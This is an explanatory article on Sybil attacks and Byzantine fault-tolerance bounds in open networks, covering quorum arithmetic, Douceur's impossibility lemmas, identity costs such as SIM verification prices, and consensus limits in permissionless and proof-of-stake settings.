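# Sybil attacks and fault bounds in open networks

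## Agreement among members who may be faulty

In a Sybil attack, one participant in a computer network poses as many. It does most harm in systems that decide things by counting, such as a shared ledger that accepts a payment once enough machines have signed it, or a storage network that keeps each file on several computers in case some fail. Since about 1980, computer scientists have known how to keep such systems working while some members break down or cheat. A system's fault bound is the largest share of faulty members under which its guarantees still hold. The usual bounds, one third and one half, assume a list of members on which each party appears once, but a network that anyone can join has no such list.

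### Why systems copy their work

Any computer fails now and then, so the standard remedy is to give the same job to several and take the majority answer. Lamport, Shostak and Pease wrote in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that they knew of no other way to build a reliable system, short of using parts that never fail. The same method applies to redundant circuits on a chip and to redundant missile-defence sites that have to survive a nuclear strike.

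Majority voting only helps if the working computers start from the same data. Suppose several sites take readings from one radar. A broken radar may give different values to different sites, and then two working sites compute different answers. Connecting all the sites to one wire does not solve this, because a faulty unit can put a marginal signal on the wire that some receivers read as 0 and others as 1. The sites have to exchange messages and agree on a single value for the reading.

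Lamport and colleagues presented this problem as a story about generals because Lamport had noticed that an older puzzle got a lot of attention for its story about philosophers at a table. Divisions of the Byzantine army surround a city, their generals communicate only by messenger, and some are traitors. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he sent.

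With three generals, one traitor can prevent agreement. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant reports hearing "retreat". One of the two is lying, and he cannot tell which. If he always obeys the commander, a treacherous commander can order one lieutenant to attack and the other to retreat. A fourth general fixes the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the others what he heard and follows the majority of his three values. If one lieutenant lies, the two honest reports outvote him. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants hold the same three values, so they at least make the same choice. Withstanding m traitors with unsigned messages takes 3m + 1 generals.

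A Byzantine member may behave in any way. It can crash, stop sending messages, follow the rules for a year and then break them, or send one vote to half the group and the opposite vote to the rest. Byzantine members may also coordinate with each other. The definition covers software bugs as well as malice, which is useful because the two can be hard to tell apart from outside.

### Safety, liveness and time

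Ledgers and replicated databases run this kind of agreement repeatedly to build one ordered record. Designers want it to guarantee both safety, which means that honest members never accept conflicting results, and liveness, which means that honest members eventually get a result. It is easy to have one without the other. For example, a system that never decides anything is safe but not live. In a payment system, a loss of safety can let somebody spend the same money twice, while a loss of liveness delays payments.

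How many faults a system can withstand depends on how long messages can take to arrive. In a synchronous network every message arrives within a known time, so if an expected message hasn't arrived by then, its sender is faulty. Real networks often can't guarantee this. In 1988 Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer defined a middle case in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*. In their best-known version of a partially synchronous network, messages may take arbitrarily long until some moment, the global stabilization time, and arrive within a known time after it. No member knows in advance when that moment will come. (In their other version a time limit always holds, but nobody knows what it is.) With the first version, designers require safety at all times but liveness only after the global stabilization time. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because if delays are never limited, no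 deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement when even one member may crash.

It is dangerous to guess a time limit and treat any member who misses it as faulty. Castro and Liskov (1999) point out in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* that an attacker can slow down honest members until the others expel them, which is generally easier than breaking into an honest member's machine.

### Why the limit is one third

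Castro and Liskov designed a protocol for groups of n = 3f + 1 members, of whom at most f are Byzantine. A leader proposes an order for the incoming requests, and the members then vote in two rounds. The second round ensures that a decision survives a change of leader. At each step a member waits for 2f + 1 matching votes, including its own. This many votes form a quorum, and any two quorums share at least one honest member. Castro and Liskov's replicated file server, which used the protocol, ran only 3% slower than an ordinary one.

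With four members, f = 1 and a quorum is three. Any two quorums share at least 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 members. At most one member is Byzantine, so at least one honest member belongs to both quorums. An honest member votes for only one result at each place in the record, so two conflicting results cannot both collect three votes. The system can also keep reaching decisions, because the three honest members form a quorum without the fourth.

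With 100 members, f = 33 and a quorum is 67. Any two quorums share at least 67 + 67 − 100 = 34 members. At most 33 of these are Byzantine, so at least one is honest. If 33 members are Byzantine, the 67 honest members are exactly enough to form a quorum alone.

If one more member turns Byzantine, there are 34 Byzantine members and 66 honest ones. The attacker waits until slow messages temporarily cut off 33 of the honest members from the other 33. The Byzantine members then vote for one payment in their messages to the first group and for a conflicting payment in their messages to the second. Each group counts 33 + 34 = 67 votes, which is a quorum, so the two groups accept conflicting payments and safety fails.

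Raising the quorum to 68 votes restores safety, because any two quorums then share at least 36 members, more than the 34 Byzantine ones. But only 66 members are honest, so the Byzantine members can block every decision by not voting.

The same arithmetic works for any numbers. If a quorum has q members, liveness requires q ≤ n − f, since the honest members must be able to form a quorum by themselves. Safety requires 2q − n > f, since the overlap between any two quorums must be larger than the number of Byzantine members. A value of q can satisfy both only if 2(n − f) − n > f, which simplifies to n > 3f. This argument covers only one kind of voting scheme, but Dwork and colleagues proved that every protocol needs n > 3f under partial synchrony, even if members sign their messages.

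A designer who cares more about one guarantee can move the threshold. A quorum of 80 out of 100 keeps the system safe with 59 Byzantine members, but 21 silent members stop it. *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) gives the exact limit on this trade-off. If safety holds against any attacker with less than a share α of the members, and liveness against any attacker with less than a share β, then α + 2β can be at most 1. The one-third threshold is the point where α and β are equal.

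### Where one half comes from

Synchrony weakens the tradeoff between safety and liveness. The shares of Byzantine members that the two guarantees can tolerate may add up to 1, so a protocol can keep both as long as fewer than half the members are Byzantine. This result assumes that members sign their messages and that outsiders must be able to check the outcome, and under those conditions an honest majority is both necessary and sufficient.

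The number of faulty members a protocol can tolerate also depends on how outsiders follow it. Lamport and colleagues showed that with signed messages the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are, and textbooks credit a 1983 protocol by Dolev and Strong with withstanding 99% faulty members. Yet people still worry about attackers with 51%. In *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right*, Sridhar, Tas and colleagues (2024) attribute the difference to people who read the result without helping to produce it, such as a merchant who checks that a payment went through before shipping the goods. The 99% figure holds for readers who watch the protocol from its first moment and pass on the messages they receive. Many readers only listen, or look in long after the start, and for them no protocol can keep both guarantees once half the members are Byzantine.

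| Network | Signatures | Who must be able to rely on the result | Byzantine share that members can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | no | members | under one third |
| Synchronous | yes | members present throughout | any |
| Synchronous | yes | outsiders too | under one half |
| Partially synchronous | yes or no | members or outsiders | under one third |

Open systems nearly always have outsiders to satisfy, so one third and one half are the figures that matter in practice.

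### Keys, signatures and hashes

A member who wants to sign messages first generates a pair of keys, which are large numbers. The member keeps the private key secret and shares the public key with everyone. Computing the public key from the private key is quick, but nobody knows a feasible way to compute the private key from the public one.

A digital signature is a number that the sender computes from a message and a private key. Anyone with the corresponding public key can check that the signature matches the message. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key, and changing even one character of the message makes the signature invalid. Members can therefore relay each other's votes without being able to forge them. Signatures also provide evidence of cheating. If a treacherous commander signs both "attack" and "retreat", his lieutenants can compare the orders and know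 that he lied.

A hash function turns data of any length into a hash, a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same data always gives the same hash, but nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash, or recover an unknown input from its hash. Members can therefore vote on the hash of a long request and be sure they are all voting on the same request.

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular private key signed the message, but not who the holder is or how many other keys they have.

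### What the bound takes for granted

The quorum argument used the numbers 67 and 100 as if they came from nowhere. They come from a set of assumptions about membership, which are reasonable for a bank running its own servers and much less so elsewhere:

- The list of members is fixed and everyone knows it. In Castro and Liskov's system each machine knows the public keys of all the others. Without the list there is no n, and so no way to tell whether 67 votes are a quorum.
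- Each entity has one entry. The overlap argument counts entries, but the thing it needs to limit is the influence of the parties behind them.
- Everyone on the list is present. An honest member whose machine is switched off hurts liveness just as a silent Byzantine one does. With 100 members and a quorum of 67, 33 honest absences use up the whole allowance before any attacker has arrived.
- The number of faults does not depend on what the attacker would like it to be. The theorem begins "if at most f members are faulty" and offers no reason to believe it.

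Castro and Liskov assumed that machines fail independently. They added that for this to hold under malicious attack, each machine should run different software on a different operating system, with its own administrator and root password. If all 100 machines run the same program, one flaw in it can raise the number of faulty machines, f, from 0 to 100 within hours.

*Permissionless Consensus* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2023) distinguishes four settings. In the most restrictive, called the permissioned setting, the list of participants is fixed, each participant has one entry, and everyone is active. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden remark that many protocols designed for this setting are not well defined outside it. For example, an instruction to wait for votes from two thirds of the members means nothing if the number of members is unknown, or if one member can pass for several.

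### Identities, entities and Sybils

The terms for that last problem come from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, best known for arguing that without a central authority such attacks are practically always possible. An entity is a distinct real actor, such as a person, company or computer. An identity is a persistent name under which messages arrive. Participants in a network see only each other's identities and have to guess how many entities are behind them. A user who stores backup copies of a file with three identities may have put all three on the same disk.

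A Sybil is an extra identity controlled by an entity that already has one. Douceur credits the name to Brian Zill, his colleague at Microsoft Research. It refers to the book *Sybil*, a case study of a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. An older term from the Cypherpunks mailing list, "pseudospoofing", never caught on as widely. The owner of a Sybil may mean no harm. For example, a company might run five identities so that it has spares. Their votes will still tend to go wrong together, so a protocol is mistaken if it counts them as five independent members.

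For Douceur, the straightforward form of an identity is the hash of a public key. Anyone can make one without help or permission by picking a random private key, computing the public key and hashing it. An ordinary laptop can generate thousands of keys a second. Suppose a network admits anyone who presents a key, and 67 honest parties have joined with one key each. An attacker who joins with 34 keys then holds 34 of the 101 places, just over a third, and can cast a validly signed vote from each.

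## Checking whether a fault bound survives free identities

The number of false identities needed to break a given bound depends on the number of honest ones. With h honest identities and s Sybils, the attacker's share is s/(h + s), which reaches one third when s = h/2 and one half when s = h. If a network has 70 honest members and a one-third bound, 35 Sybils break it, because 35 is a third of 105. For any other threshold τ, *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of Sybils as τh/(1 − τ), rounded up. Ordinary faults count toward the same bound, so if 10 of the 70 members are Byzantine, 20 Sybils are enough, because 30 is a third of 90.

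Recruiting more honest members doesn't help when Sybils are free. To grow from 70 honest members to 70,000, the network has to find 69,930 more real people or companies, while the attacker only has to generate 35,000 keys instead of 35, which still takes under a minute. Recruitment starts to help once each identity has a price, because at $1 per Sybil the same growth raises the cost of the attack from $35 to $35,000.

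### What an honest member can test

A designer can try to preserve the fault bound by testing newcomers. Douceur's 2002 paper mostly examines how well any such test could work, using a model that favors the defender. The network is synchronous, honest entities present one identity each, and nobody can block others' messages or break the cryptography. The model has no authority that certifies identities. It also leaves out direct cables between participants, because a cable already identifies a distinct machine at the other end. Sybils that pass the tests under these conditions will also pass them on the real internet.

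Without an authority, an honest participant can either test an identity directly or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for it. A direct test must be a task that one entity could not perform for two identities at once. Douceur suggested answering within a short time window, storing a large amount of random data, or solving a computational puzzle. He proved four lemmas, two about direct tests and two about vouching.

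The weakest honest participant has to be able to pass the test, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can present ρ identities (Lemma 1). This is because ρ machines as weak as that participant's could present ρ identities, and the attacker has their combined resources. If an old phone has to be able to pass, someone with a machine 1,000 times as fast can present 1,000 identities.

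If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can present any number of identities by using the same processor to pass each test under a new name (Lemma 2). Storage tests are a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for random excerpts of the stored data and drop any identity that no longer has them. But such a test permanently fills most of everyone's disk, unless the data was worth storing anyway.

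Vouching has similar problems. If a participant accepts any newcomer that q accepted identities vouch for, then q faulty entities can join with one identity each and vouch for as many invented identities as they like (Lemma 3). A smaller group of f faulty entities can do the same if it has the combined resources of q + f minimal entities. The extra f allows for rounding, since an entity with 2.9 times the minimum resources can present only two identities.

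Even a single attacker with the weakest possible machine can use vouching to gain multiple identities if honest participants test newcomers at different times (Lemma 4). Suppose there are 1,000 honest participants and a newcomer needs 50 vouchers. The attacker divides the 1,000 into 20 groups of 50, passes the first group's tests under one identity, then repeats this with a new identity for each remaining group. Each of the 20 identities gets 50 honest vouchers. In general, with |C| honest participants and q vouchers required, the attacker gets |C|/q identities, rounded down.

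Honest participants could prevent this by all testing at the same moment. Douceur showed that, at least for puzzles, a newcomer could handle the load by merging many testers' puzzles into one and solving that. If two identities send a tester the same merged solution, the tester knows that one machine is behind both. Getting thousands of strangers to test simultaneously is harder.

If each faulty entity can present g identities, a system that tolerates a share φ of faulty identities tolerates only a share φ/g of faulty entities. With φ = 1/3 and g = 20, that is one sixtieth. This formula is slightly conservative. Forty honest entities and one faulty entity with 20 identities make 60 identities, of which exactly a third are faulty, so the true limit is one entity in 41. With 1,000 honest participants, it would take 25 attackers to reach that limit. But if accepted Sybils can also vouch for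 newcomers, three attackers are enough to break the bound. They hold 60 accepted identities and a newcomer needs only 50 vouchers, so they can admit any number of further Sybils.

Douceur concluded that a large network without an authority would have to meet three conditions: all entities have nearly the same resources, everyone tests all identities at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of faulty entities in the whole system. He thought these conditions could be neither justified as assumptions nor met in practice.

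### Why a cleverer protocol does not help

Douceur's lemmas are about telling identities apart, so they leave open whether a protocol could reach agreement without telling them apart. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden ruled this out in Proposition 3.1. In their version of the agreement problem, each party starts with a 0 or a 1. All honest parties must settle on the same value, and if every party started with the same value, they must settle on that one. If parties can have unlimited identities and nothing limits their resources, no protocol can guarantee this, however small the Byzantine share. This holds even if the network is synchronous, every party is always online, and the set of parties is known, as long as nobody knows which identities belong to whom.

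The proof compares three situations, each with 100 parties, of whom one or two are Byzantine. In every situation 198 identities send messages, and only their owners differ. Ninety-nine of the identities (group A) behave exactly like honest parties that started with 0, and the other 99 (group B) behave exactly like honest parties that started with 1.

| Situation | Who runs group A | Who runs group B | What honest parties must do |
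|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 honest parties | one attacker | settle on 0, since everybody started with 0 |
| 2 | one honest party; an attacker runs the other 98 identities | 98 honest parties; the attacker runs the last identity | agree with each other |
| 3 | two attackers | 98 honest parties; an attacker runs the last identity | settle on 1, since everybody started with 1 |

In situation 2, the one honest party in group A receives the same messages as in situation 1, so it settles on 0. The 98 honest parties in group B have to agree with it, so they also settle on 0. But those 98 cannot distinguish situation 2 from situation 3, so they settle on 0 there too, which is wrong. Two attackers are 2% of 100 parties, and the same argument works in a larger network, where they are an even smaller share.

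Pass and Shi had already proved lower bounds of this kind for open networks in *Rethinking Large-Scale Consensus* (2018). The impossibility comes from the unlimited supply of identities. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden point out that it disappears if every party has exactly one identity, even when nobody knows in advance who the parties are. They conclude that a workable bound has to limit something scarce and costly, so that an attacker cannot pose as many parties.

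*Sybil attack vulnerability trilemma* (2024) contains a theorem that sounds similar: no blockchain can be open to everyone, free to join and resistant to Sybil attacks. The theorem is weaker evidence because it follows almost immediately from the definitions. A system counts as vulnerable if newcomers can come to produce most of the record at negligible cost, and as open if they can do so at all, however high the cost. The definition of "free" also ignores money that participants have to lock up, so Ethereum, which requires a large deposit, counts as free but not open.

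### Two ways around Douceur's conditions

Douceur's model ignores the fact that machines have locations. Bazzi and Konjevod, in *On the Establishment of Distinct Identities in Overlay Networks*, built a test on this. A machine can delay its reply to a message and so appear farther away than it is, but it cannot appear closer. (The message contains a random string that the reply has to repeat, so nobody can answer early.)

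Suppose two honest machines, A and B, are 1,000 km apart, and the network has a single attacker, 300 km from A. The attacker is at least 700 km from B, so none of the attacker's identities can prove that they are within 500 km of B. A user who wants ten reliable copies of a file gives it to ten identities within 500 km of A and ten within 500 km of B. The attacker may control all ten near A, but the ten near B are honest. The user never learns which ten are honest and doesn't need to. Bazzi and Konjevod's main insight was that redundancy only requires a group to contain enough distinct entities, which is easier to establish than whether two particular identities are distinct.

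More measuring machines, or beacons, give stronger tests. On a flat surface, three honest beacons can catch a lone attacker who pretends to be at another point inside the triangle they form, however much computing power the attacker has. The number of beacons required rises by two for each one that may be corrupt. However, three attacking machines working together, one close to each beacon, can fake any point in the triangle. Beacons can limit this by varying the range of their broadcasts, so that a machine in the wrong place cannot tell which messages should have reached the faked point. With this change, k corrupt machines can fake at most k² locations. If identities appear at 100 different locations and at most five machines are corrupt, at least 75 of the identities are honest. This method suits radio networks better than the internet.

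Bazzi and Konjevod present their result as a counterexample to Lemma 4, because accepted identities can now safely admit others without everybody testing at once. Douceur's second condition is therefore not strictly necessary. But location tests need a first set of beacons that are distinct and mostly honest, and Bazzi and Konjevod suggest finding them with either Douceur's resource tests or a central authority. Delays also have to reflect distance, and a corrupt machine that relays messages can lengthen them. Location testing has since become more practical. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a working service that locates internet addresses to within 100 km over much of the area it covers, despite Byzantine participants.

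The bigger limitation is that location tests can distinguish machines but not their owners. Somebody who rents servers in 50 cities has 50 distinct locations and passes every test. The tests therefore make each new identity cost roughly as much as a server in a new place, but they don't show how many parties are taking part.

A more radical answer is to make influence proportional to a resource instead of counting identities. Douceur needed equal resources because every accepted identity counted the same. With proportional influence, a party with 10% of the computing power has 10% of the influence, whether it uses one key or a thousand. Bitcoin does this through proof of work. Reusing a machine under several names gains nothing, because each computation counts only once. The fault bound becomes a limit on the share of the resource that Byzantine parties hold, and Proposition 3.1 shows that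 this sort of limit is necessary.

Douceur's conclusion holds up well for networks that want one vote per party, but much less well for open networks in general. When votes are weighted by computing power, though, limiting attackers to less than half of that power does not prevent a few parties from holding the rest, and a single rich party may exceed the limit alone.

### Finding the hidden authority

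Some systems count identities, claim to have no authority, and still survive. Usually somebody outside the system is limiting the supply of identities. Douceur gave the example of CFS, a cooperative storage system that named each machine partly by a hash of its internet address. CFS had no membership office, but it relied on ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the allocation of internet addresses. Another system, EMBASSY, recognised machines by keys built into their hardware and so relied on the company behind the hardware, Wave Systems. There is nothing wrong with relying on an authority, but the people who judge the system should know which one it is. They can find out as follows:

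1. Try to get a second identity, and then a thousandth. Note what runs out first, e.g. addresses, phone numbers, devices or money. If nothing runs out, the fault bound is worthless.
2. Find out who hands out the thing that ran out. This is the hidden authority. Check whether it would notice the same applicant coming back, a weakness that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) raises for AI agents that register repeatedly.
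3. Find out how many identities one unit supports, since several accounts may share a phone number.
4. Multiply the number of Sybils needed by the price of each, and compare the total with what an attacker could gain.
5. Ask who can change the rules of supply, and whether they know that the system depends on them.

For a network that asks for a phone number, the hidden authorities are the phone companies and the governments that regulate SIM cards. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, a text-message verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the US and $0.10 in the UK in the year to July 2025. It attributes Japan's high price to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. An attacker facing a million honest accounts needs 500,000 false ones to control one third of the total. At these prices, verifying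 them would cost about $2.5 million with Japanese numbers and $50,000 with British ones.

Prices stay low because one SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. In October 2025, Europol and police from four countries seized 40,000 SIM cards from one network. TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart* links that network to over 49 million accounts, or about 1,200 per card. A designer who assumes one number per account will therefore overestimate the cost of an attack. Maleki and colleagues calculated from 2013–2014 prices for Google accounts that the estimate would be 1.6 to 4.3 times too high. They found that a strict enough limit on accounts per number removes the error without raising the price for an honest user with one account. Raising the price of verification may burden only honest users if attackers buy SIM cards in bulk instead.

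The rules that limit how many identities an attacker can obtain can also change after a designer has calculated a fault bound. Tor, an anonymity network, limits the number of relays (the machines that pass on its traffic) per internet address, and in 2023 it raised that limit from two to eight. Maleki and colleagues calculated the effect on Tor's hidden-service directories, where every relay counts equally. Against 2,814 honest relays, an attacker needs 938 relays to hold a quarter of the positions. Running that many required 469 addresses under the old limit and requires 118 under the new one. In their model, the cost of the attack fell by 8% to 72%, depending on how expensive an address is compared with running a relay.

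Tor's operators changed one of their own rules, but CFS was exposed to a change that had nothing to do with file storage. IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, was due to get a privacy feature that lets a machine make up part of its own address so that it is harder to track. Douceur warned that the feature would remove much of the central allocation on which CFS relied.

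## What can be promised when participants are unknown or come and go

Weighting votes by computing power or locked-up money makes Sybils useless, but quorums still have two other problems. A quorum of two thirds of the votes depends on the total, which may be unknown, and enough voters have to be online to reach it. In an open network, participants can turn off their machines at any moment without telling the others.

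Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden divide the difficulty of open networks into three problems. A protocol's designers don't know who will run it or how many participants there will be, participants can start and stop whenever they like, and each participant can use any number of identities. A system can have one of these problems without the others, as when a bank's own servers have known owners and one identity each but still crash. The three problems lead to different impossibility theorems, so a designer who hits a limit should find out which problem causes it, because it may be possible to remove that one.

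### Four settings

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden order their four settings by how much a protocol can assume about who is taking part at the moment:

- In the fully permissionless setting it can assume nothing. The usual example is Bitcoin, where influence comes from hashrate, the number of puzzle attempts a participant can make per second. Nobody can see how much hardware the others own or whether it is running.
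- In the dynamically available setting there is a public list of identities, such as the keys that currently have stake (currency locked up in the protocol). Only identities on the list can take part, but any number of them may be offline. The model just requires that at least one honest stakeholder is online. Ouroboros, the protocol behind the cryptocurrency Cardano, belongs here.
- In the quasi-permissionless setting there is the same kind of list, and every honest participant on it is online all the time. Algorand, another cryptocurrency, needs this.
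- The permissioned setting is the classical one, with a fixed list and everyone online. Tendermint is the standard example. Its documentation leaves the choice of members to "some external process", so blockchains that build on it, such as Cosmos, have to add their own.

In the two middle settings, the list changes as people buy, sell and withdraw stake. Two honest participants can hold different versions of it if one has received messages that the other hasn't.

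Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden dispute the argument that proof of stake is permissioned because you can only join if somebody sells you the currency. They reply that failing to find enough Ether (Ethereum's currency) on an exchange is about as unlikely as failing to find enough Bitcoin mining hardware. They don't count a protocol as quasi-permissionless if it uses proof of work once to pick a committee and then leaves that committee in charge forever. A quasi-permissionless protocol must eventually remove participants who no longer hold any stake or hardware.

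The table shows how large a share of the resource Byzantine participants can hold before agreement becomes impossible.

| Setting | Synchronous network | Partially synchronous network | Can confirm at network speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully permissionless | under one half, with a small chance of error | none: impossible even if everyone is honest | no |
| Dynamically available | under one half, with a small chance of error | none: impossible even if everyone is honest | no |
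| Quasi-permissionless | under one half | under one third | yes |
| Permissioned | under one half | under one third | yes |

The big difference is between the second and third rows. A protocol can match the classical fault bounds if honest stakeholders reliably stay online, but otherwise it has no guarantee on a network with unpredictable delays.

### Offline, or just late?

That last limit is Theorem 7.2. It applies to every protocol in the dynamically available setting, and therefore also in the fully permissionless one. The argument is short. Suppose that half the stake is in Europe and half in America. As in Proposition 3.1, all must settle on one value, and on their starting value if they share it. Now compare three situations, all without a single Byzantine participant:

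1. Everyone starts with 0 and the Americans are offline for good. The setting allows this, so the Europeans have to finish without them. They settle on 0, say within an hour.
2. Everyone starts with 1 and the Europeans are offline for good. The Americans settle on 1 within an hour.
3. Everyone is online. The Europeans start with 0 and the Americans with 1. A cable fault holds up all messages between the continents for two hours.

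For those two hours, a European in situation 3 receives the same messages as in situation 1, so they settle on 0. An American receives the same messages as in situation 2 and settles on 1, so the two disagree even though nobody broke a rule.

Waiting longer doesn't help. Partial synchrony puts no known limit on how long the cable fault lasts, so the fault can outlast any fixed waiting time. If the Europeans instead wait until they hear from America, they wait forever in situation 1.

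Random choices don't help much either. Suppose the protocol fails with probability at most ε in each situation. Then in situation 3 the Europeans settle on 0 and the Americans on 1 with probability at least 1 − 2ε. This disagreement is a failure, so 1 − 2ε ≤ ε, and ε must be at least 1/3.

Database designers know this as the CAP theorem. When a network failure cuts a database in two, the database has to stop answering some requests or risk giving inconsistent answers. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden's *Byzantine Generals in the Permissionless Setting* (2021), which contains an earlier version of the result, attributes the problem to the unknown total. If half of Bitcoin's hashrate disappears, the remaining miners can't tell whether the other machines are off or unreachable. Pass and Shi had already shown for proof of work that uncertainty by a factor of two is enough to cause the problem. If a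 system has to work with anything from 1,000 to 2,000 participants, a network failure can divide 2,000 participants into two groups of 1,000, and each group has to keep operating without the other.

Earlier work had studied unknown participants without absences or Sybils. Cavin, Sasson and Schiper looked at groups in which each participant at first knows only some of the others. Okun studied participants who can't tell which channel a message came through, and showed that without signatures they can't agree deterministically, even in a synchronous network. Khanchandani and Wattenhofer came closest to an open network. Their participants are unknown, but each has one identity and is always online, and fewer than a third are Byzantine. Agreement is then possible in a synchronous network but not in a partially synchronous one. So Theorem 7.2 doesn't depend on participants coming and going, since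 it is enough that the Europeans don't know whether there are any Americans.

### Agreement without a guaranteed end

In a synchronous network, a participant whose message has not arrived by the time limit must be absent or faulty. Even so, in the fully permissionless setting, every deterministic agreement protocol has some run in which the honest participants never reach a decision (Theorem 6.1). This holds even if the Byzantine share is 0.1% and Byzantine participants do nothing worse than crash or send messages late.

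For the proof, suppose that 1,000 new participants arrive at every time step, send one message each and leave, and that at most one of them is faulty. In a permissioned group with f faulty members, an attacker eventually runs out of faulty members to use, and f + 1 rounds are enough to agree. Here a new faulty participant can arrive at every step, even though the faulty share never exceeds 0.1%.

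A state is open if the honest participants could still end up with either value. The proof first shows that the protocol can start in an open state. It divides the participants into 1,000 teams, with one member of each team arriving at every step. If all teams start with 0, the result must be 0, and if all start with 1, it must be 1. The proof then switches the teams from 0 to 1, one at a time. If none of these starting states were open, switching some single team would change the result. But that team might be the faulty one, and its members might all crash before sending anything. Nobody else would know what the team had started with, so the result could not depend on it. At least one of the starting states is therefore open.

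The attacker can then keep the state open. Suppose instead that every possible next step settles the result. If all messages arrive on time, the result is, say, 1. Since the state was open, some other next step leads to 0, and it differs only in that one faulty participant's message is late for some recipients. If we change that step so the message reaches one more recipient on time, then another, until all have it, the result must change at some point because a single recipient did or did not get the message. That recipient might crash before telling anyone, and then the others could not tell the two cases apart. So at least one next step leaves the state open, and the attacker can repeat this forever.

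This proof depends on an unlimited supply of participants who can replace each other at every step. It holds even without Sybils, when everyone has exactly one identity.

Protocols that make random choices can get around the theorem, so it is less restrictive in practice than it seems. Garay, Kiayias and Leonardos proved that participants can use Bitcoin's protocol to reach agreement with as small a chance of error as they like, if the network is synchronous and less than half the hashrate is Byzantine. Pu, Alvisi and Eyal found a protocol for participants who may fail to send or receive messages. In it, the honest participants never disagree, and they finish with probability 1, although endless runs are still conceivable.

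A public list of initial stakeholders also helps, because participants can ignore everyone else, which limits how many faulty identities can ever appear. Losa and Gafni used this to design a deterministic protocol that works if less than half the active stake is faulty and faulty participants only crash or delay messages. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden conjecture that the same is possible for arbitrary Byzantine behaviour.

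### Confirming at the speed of the network

In Castro and Liskov's protocol, a member moves on as soon as enough votes arrive, whether that takes 50 milliseconds or five seconds. A protocol is optimistically responsive if it does this at least when everyone is honest. The time to confirm a payment then depends on how fast messages actually travel, not on the longest delay the designer allowed for. Designers set that limit cautiously, so it can be much longer than the actual delay.

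Theorem 7.4 rules out optimistic responsiveness in the dynamically available setting, even if the network is synchronous and nobody is Byzantine. Suppose the limit on message delay is ten seconds, but messages within a continent take a tenth of a second. The Europeans have just come online and hear nothing from America. A responsive protocol would let them confirm a payment within about a second, because the Americans may be offline. But the Americans may have come online at the same moment and confirmed a conflicting payment, with messages across the Atlantic taking the full ten seconds. The Europeans can only find out by waiting roughly ten seconds, however fast their own connections are.

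### What full attendance makes possible

In the quasi-permissionless setting, honest stakeholders are never offline, so when a stakeholder is silent, either its message is late or it is Byzantine. Quorums can handle both cases. Theorem 9.1 gives a deterministic, optimistically responsive proof-of-stake protocol that is safe and live under partial synchrony, provided that Byzantine participants always hold less than a third of the stake.

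The protocol adapts HotStuff, a quorum protocol in the style of Castro and Liskov's, by weighting votes with stake. Each confirmed payment can change who is allowed to vote, so participants who have received different parts of the record may disagree about what counts as a quorum. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden handle this by dividing the run into epochs, each of which has to confirm the record up to a set length.

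Their protocol is also accountable. If honest participants ever accept conflicting payments, the signed messages prove that identities with at least a third of the stake cheated. Neu, Tas and Tse had shown that no protocol can guarantee this in the dynamically available setting, where a participant who arrives late can't tell which of two conflicting records is older.

The attendance assumption limits what Theorem 9.1 guarantees. Honest participants who are absent count toward the one-third fault bound, just as silent Byzantine participants do, so a designer who relies on the theorem should subtract likely absences from that bound before calculating how many attackers the system can withstand.

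### Known members who sleep

In 2017 Pass and Shi introduced the sleepy model, which isolates the problem of absent participants. The model has a fixed list of members, each with one known public key. At any moment some members are awake and the others asleep, and nobody knows which. The network is synchronous. Ideally, a protocol would need only a majority of the awake members to be honest at each moment, just as Bitcoin needs only a majority of its hashrate to be honest.

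For years, sleepy protocols needed more than an honest majority among the members awake at any given time. Suppose that 1,000 honest members are awake by day and 300 by night, while the attacker has 400 members awake by day, 100 of whom stay awake at night. Honest members always make up more than 70% of those awake. Bitcoin would be safe if these numbers were hashrate, because a machine that is off solves no puzzles. But signing takes almost no computation, so the attacker's daytime members can give their private keys to the ones who stay awake. The attacker then has 400 votes at night against 300 honest ones.

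Malkhi, Momose and Ren proved in 2023 that, because of this key-transfer attack, any protocol without time-based cryptography must heavily restrict how much attendance can vary. The early sleepy protocols required the honest members awake at any one moment to outnumber the Byzantine members awake at any other moment. Later protocols allowed the number of Byzantine members to grow but not to shrink.

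If a network starts small and grows, Byzantine members who wake up later can write a false history in which they were active from the beginning. This history may be longer than the real one, in which case a member who has just woken up and trusts the longest record will follow it.

*Fully-Fluctuating Participation in Sleepy Consensus* (Efron, Neu and Pitassi, 2025) assumes a slightly weaker attacker. In its model, Byzantine members do whatever the attacker wants while they are awake, but they never hand over their private keys. The justification is that someone who gives away the key to their stake could lose all of it. The assumption is plausible for bribed members but less so for hacked machines, since an intruder may be able to copy the key.

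Even a member who keeps their keys private can sign a whole night's votes in the evening and leave them with the attacker. To ignore such votes, honest members need a way to tell whether a signature is fresh.

### Proving that a member is awake

If a trustworthy source announced a new random number every minute, members would sign the current number along with each vote, so nobody could prepare votes in advance. But members would have to agree on the number, which may be as hard as the problem they were trying to solve.

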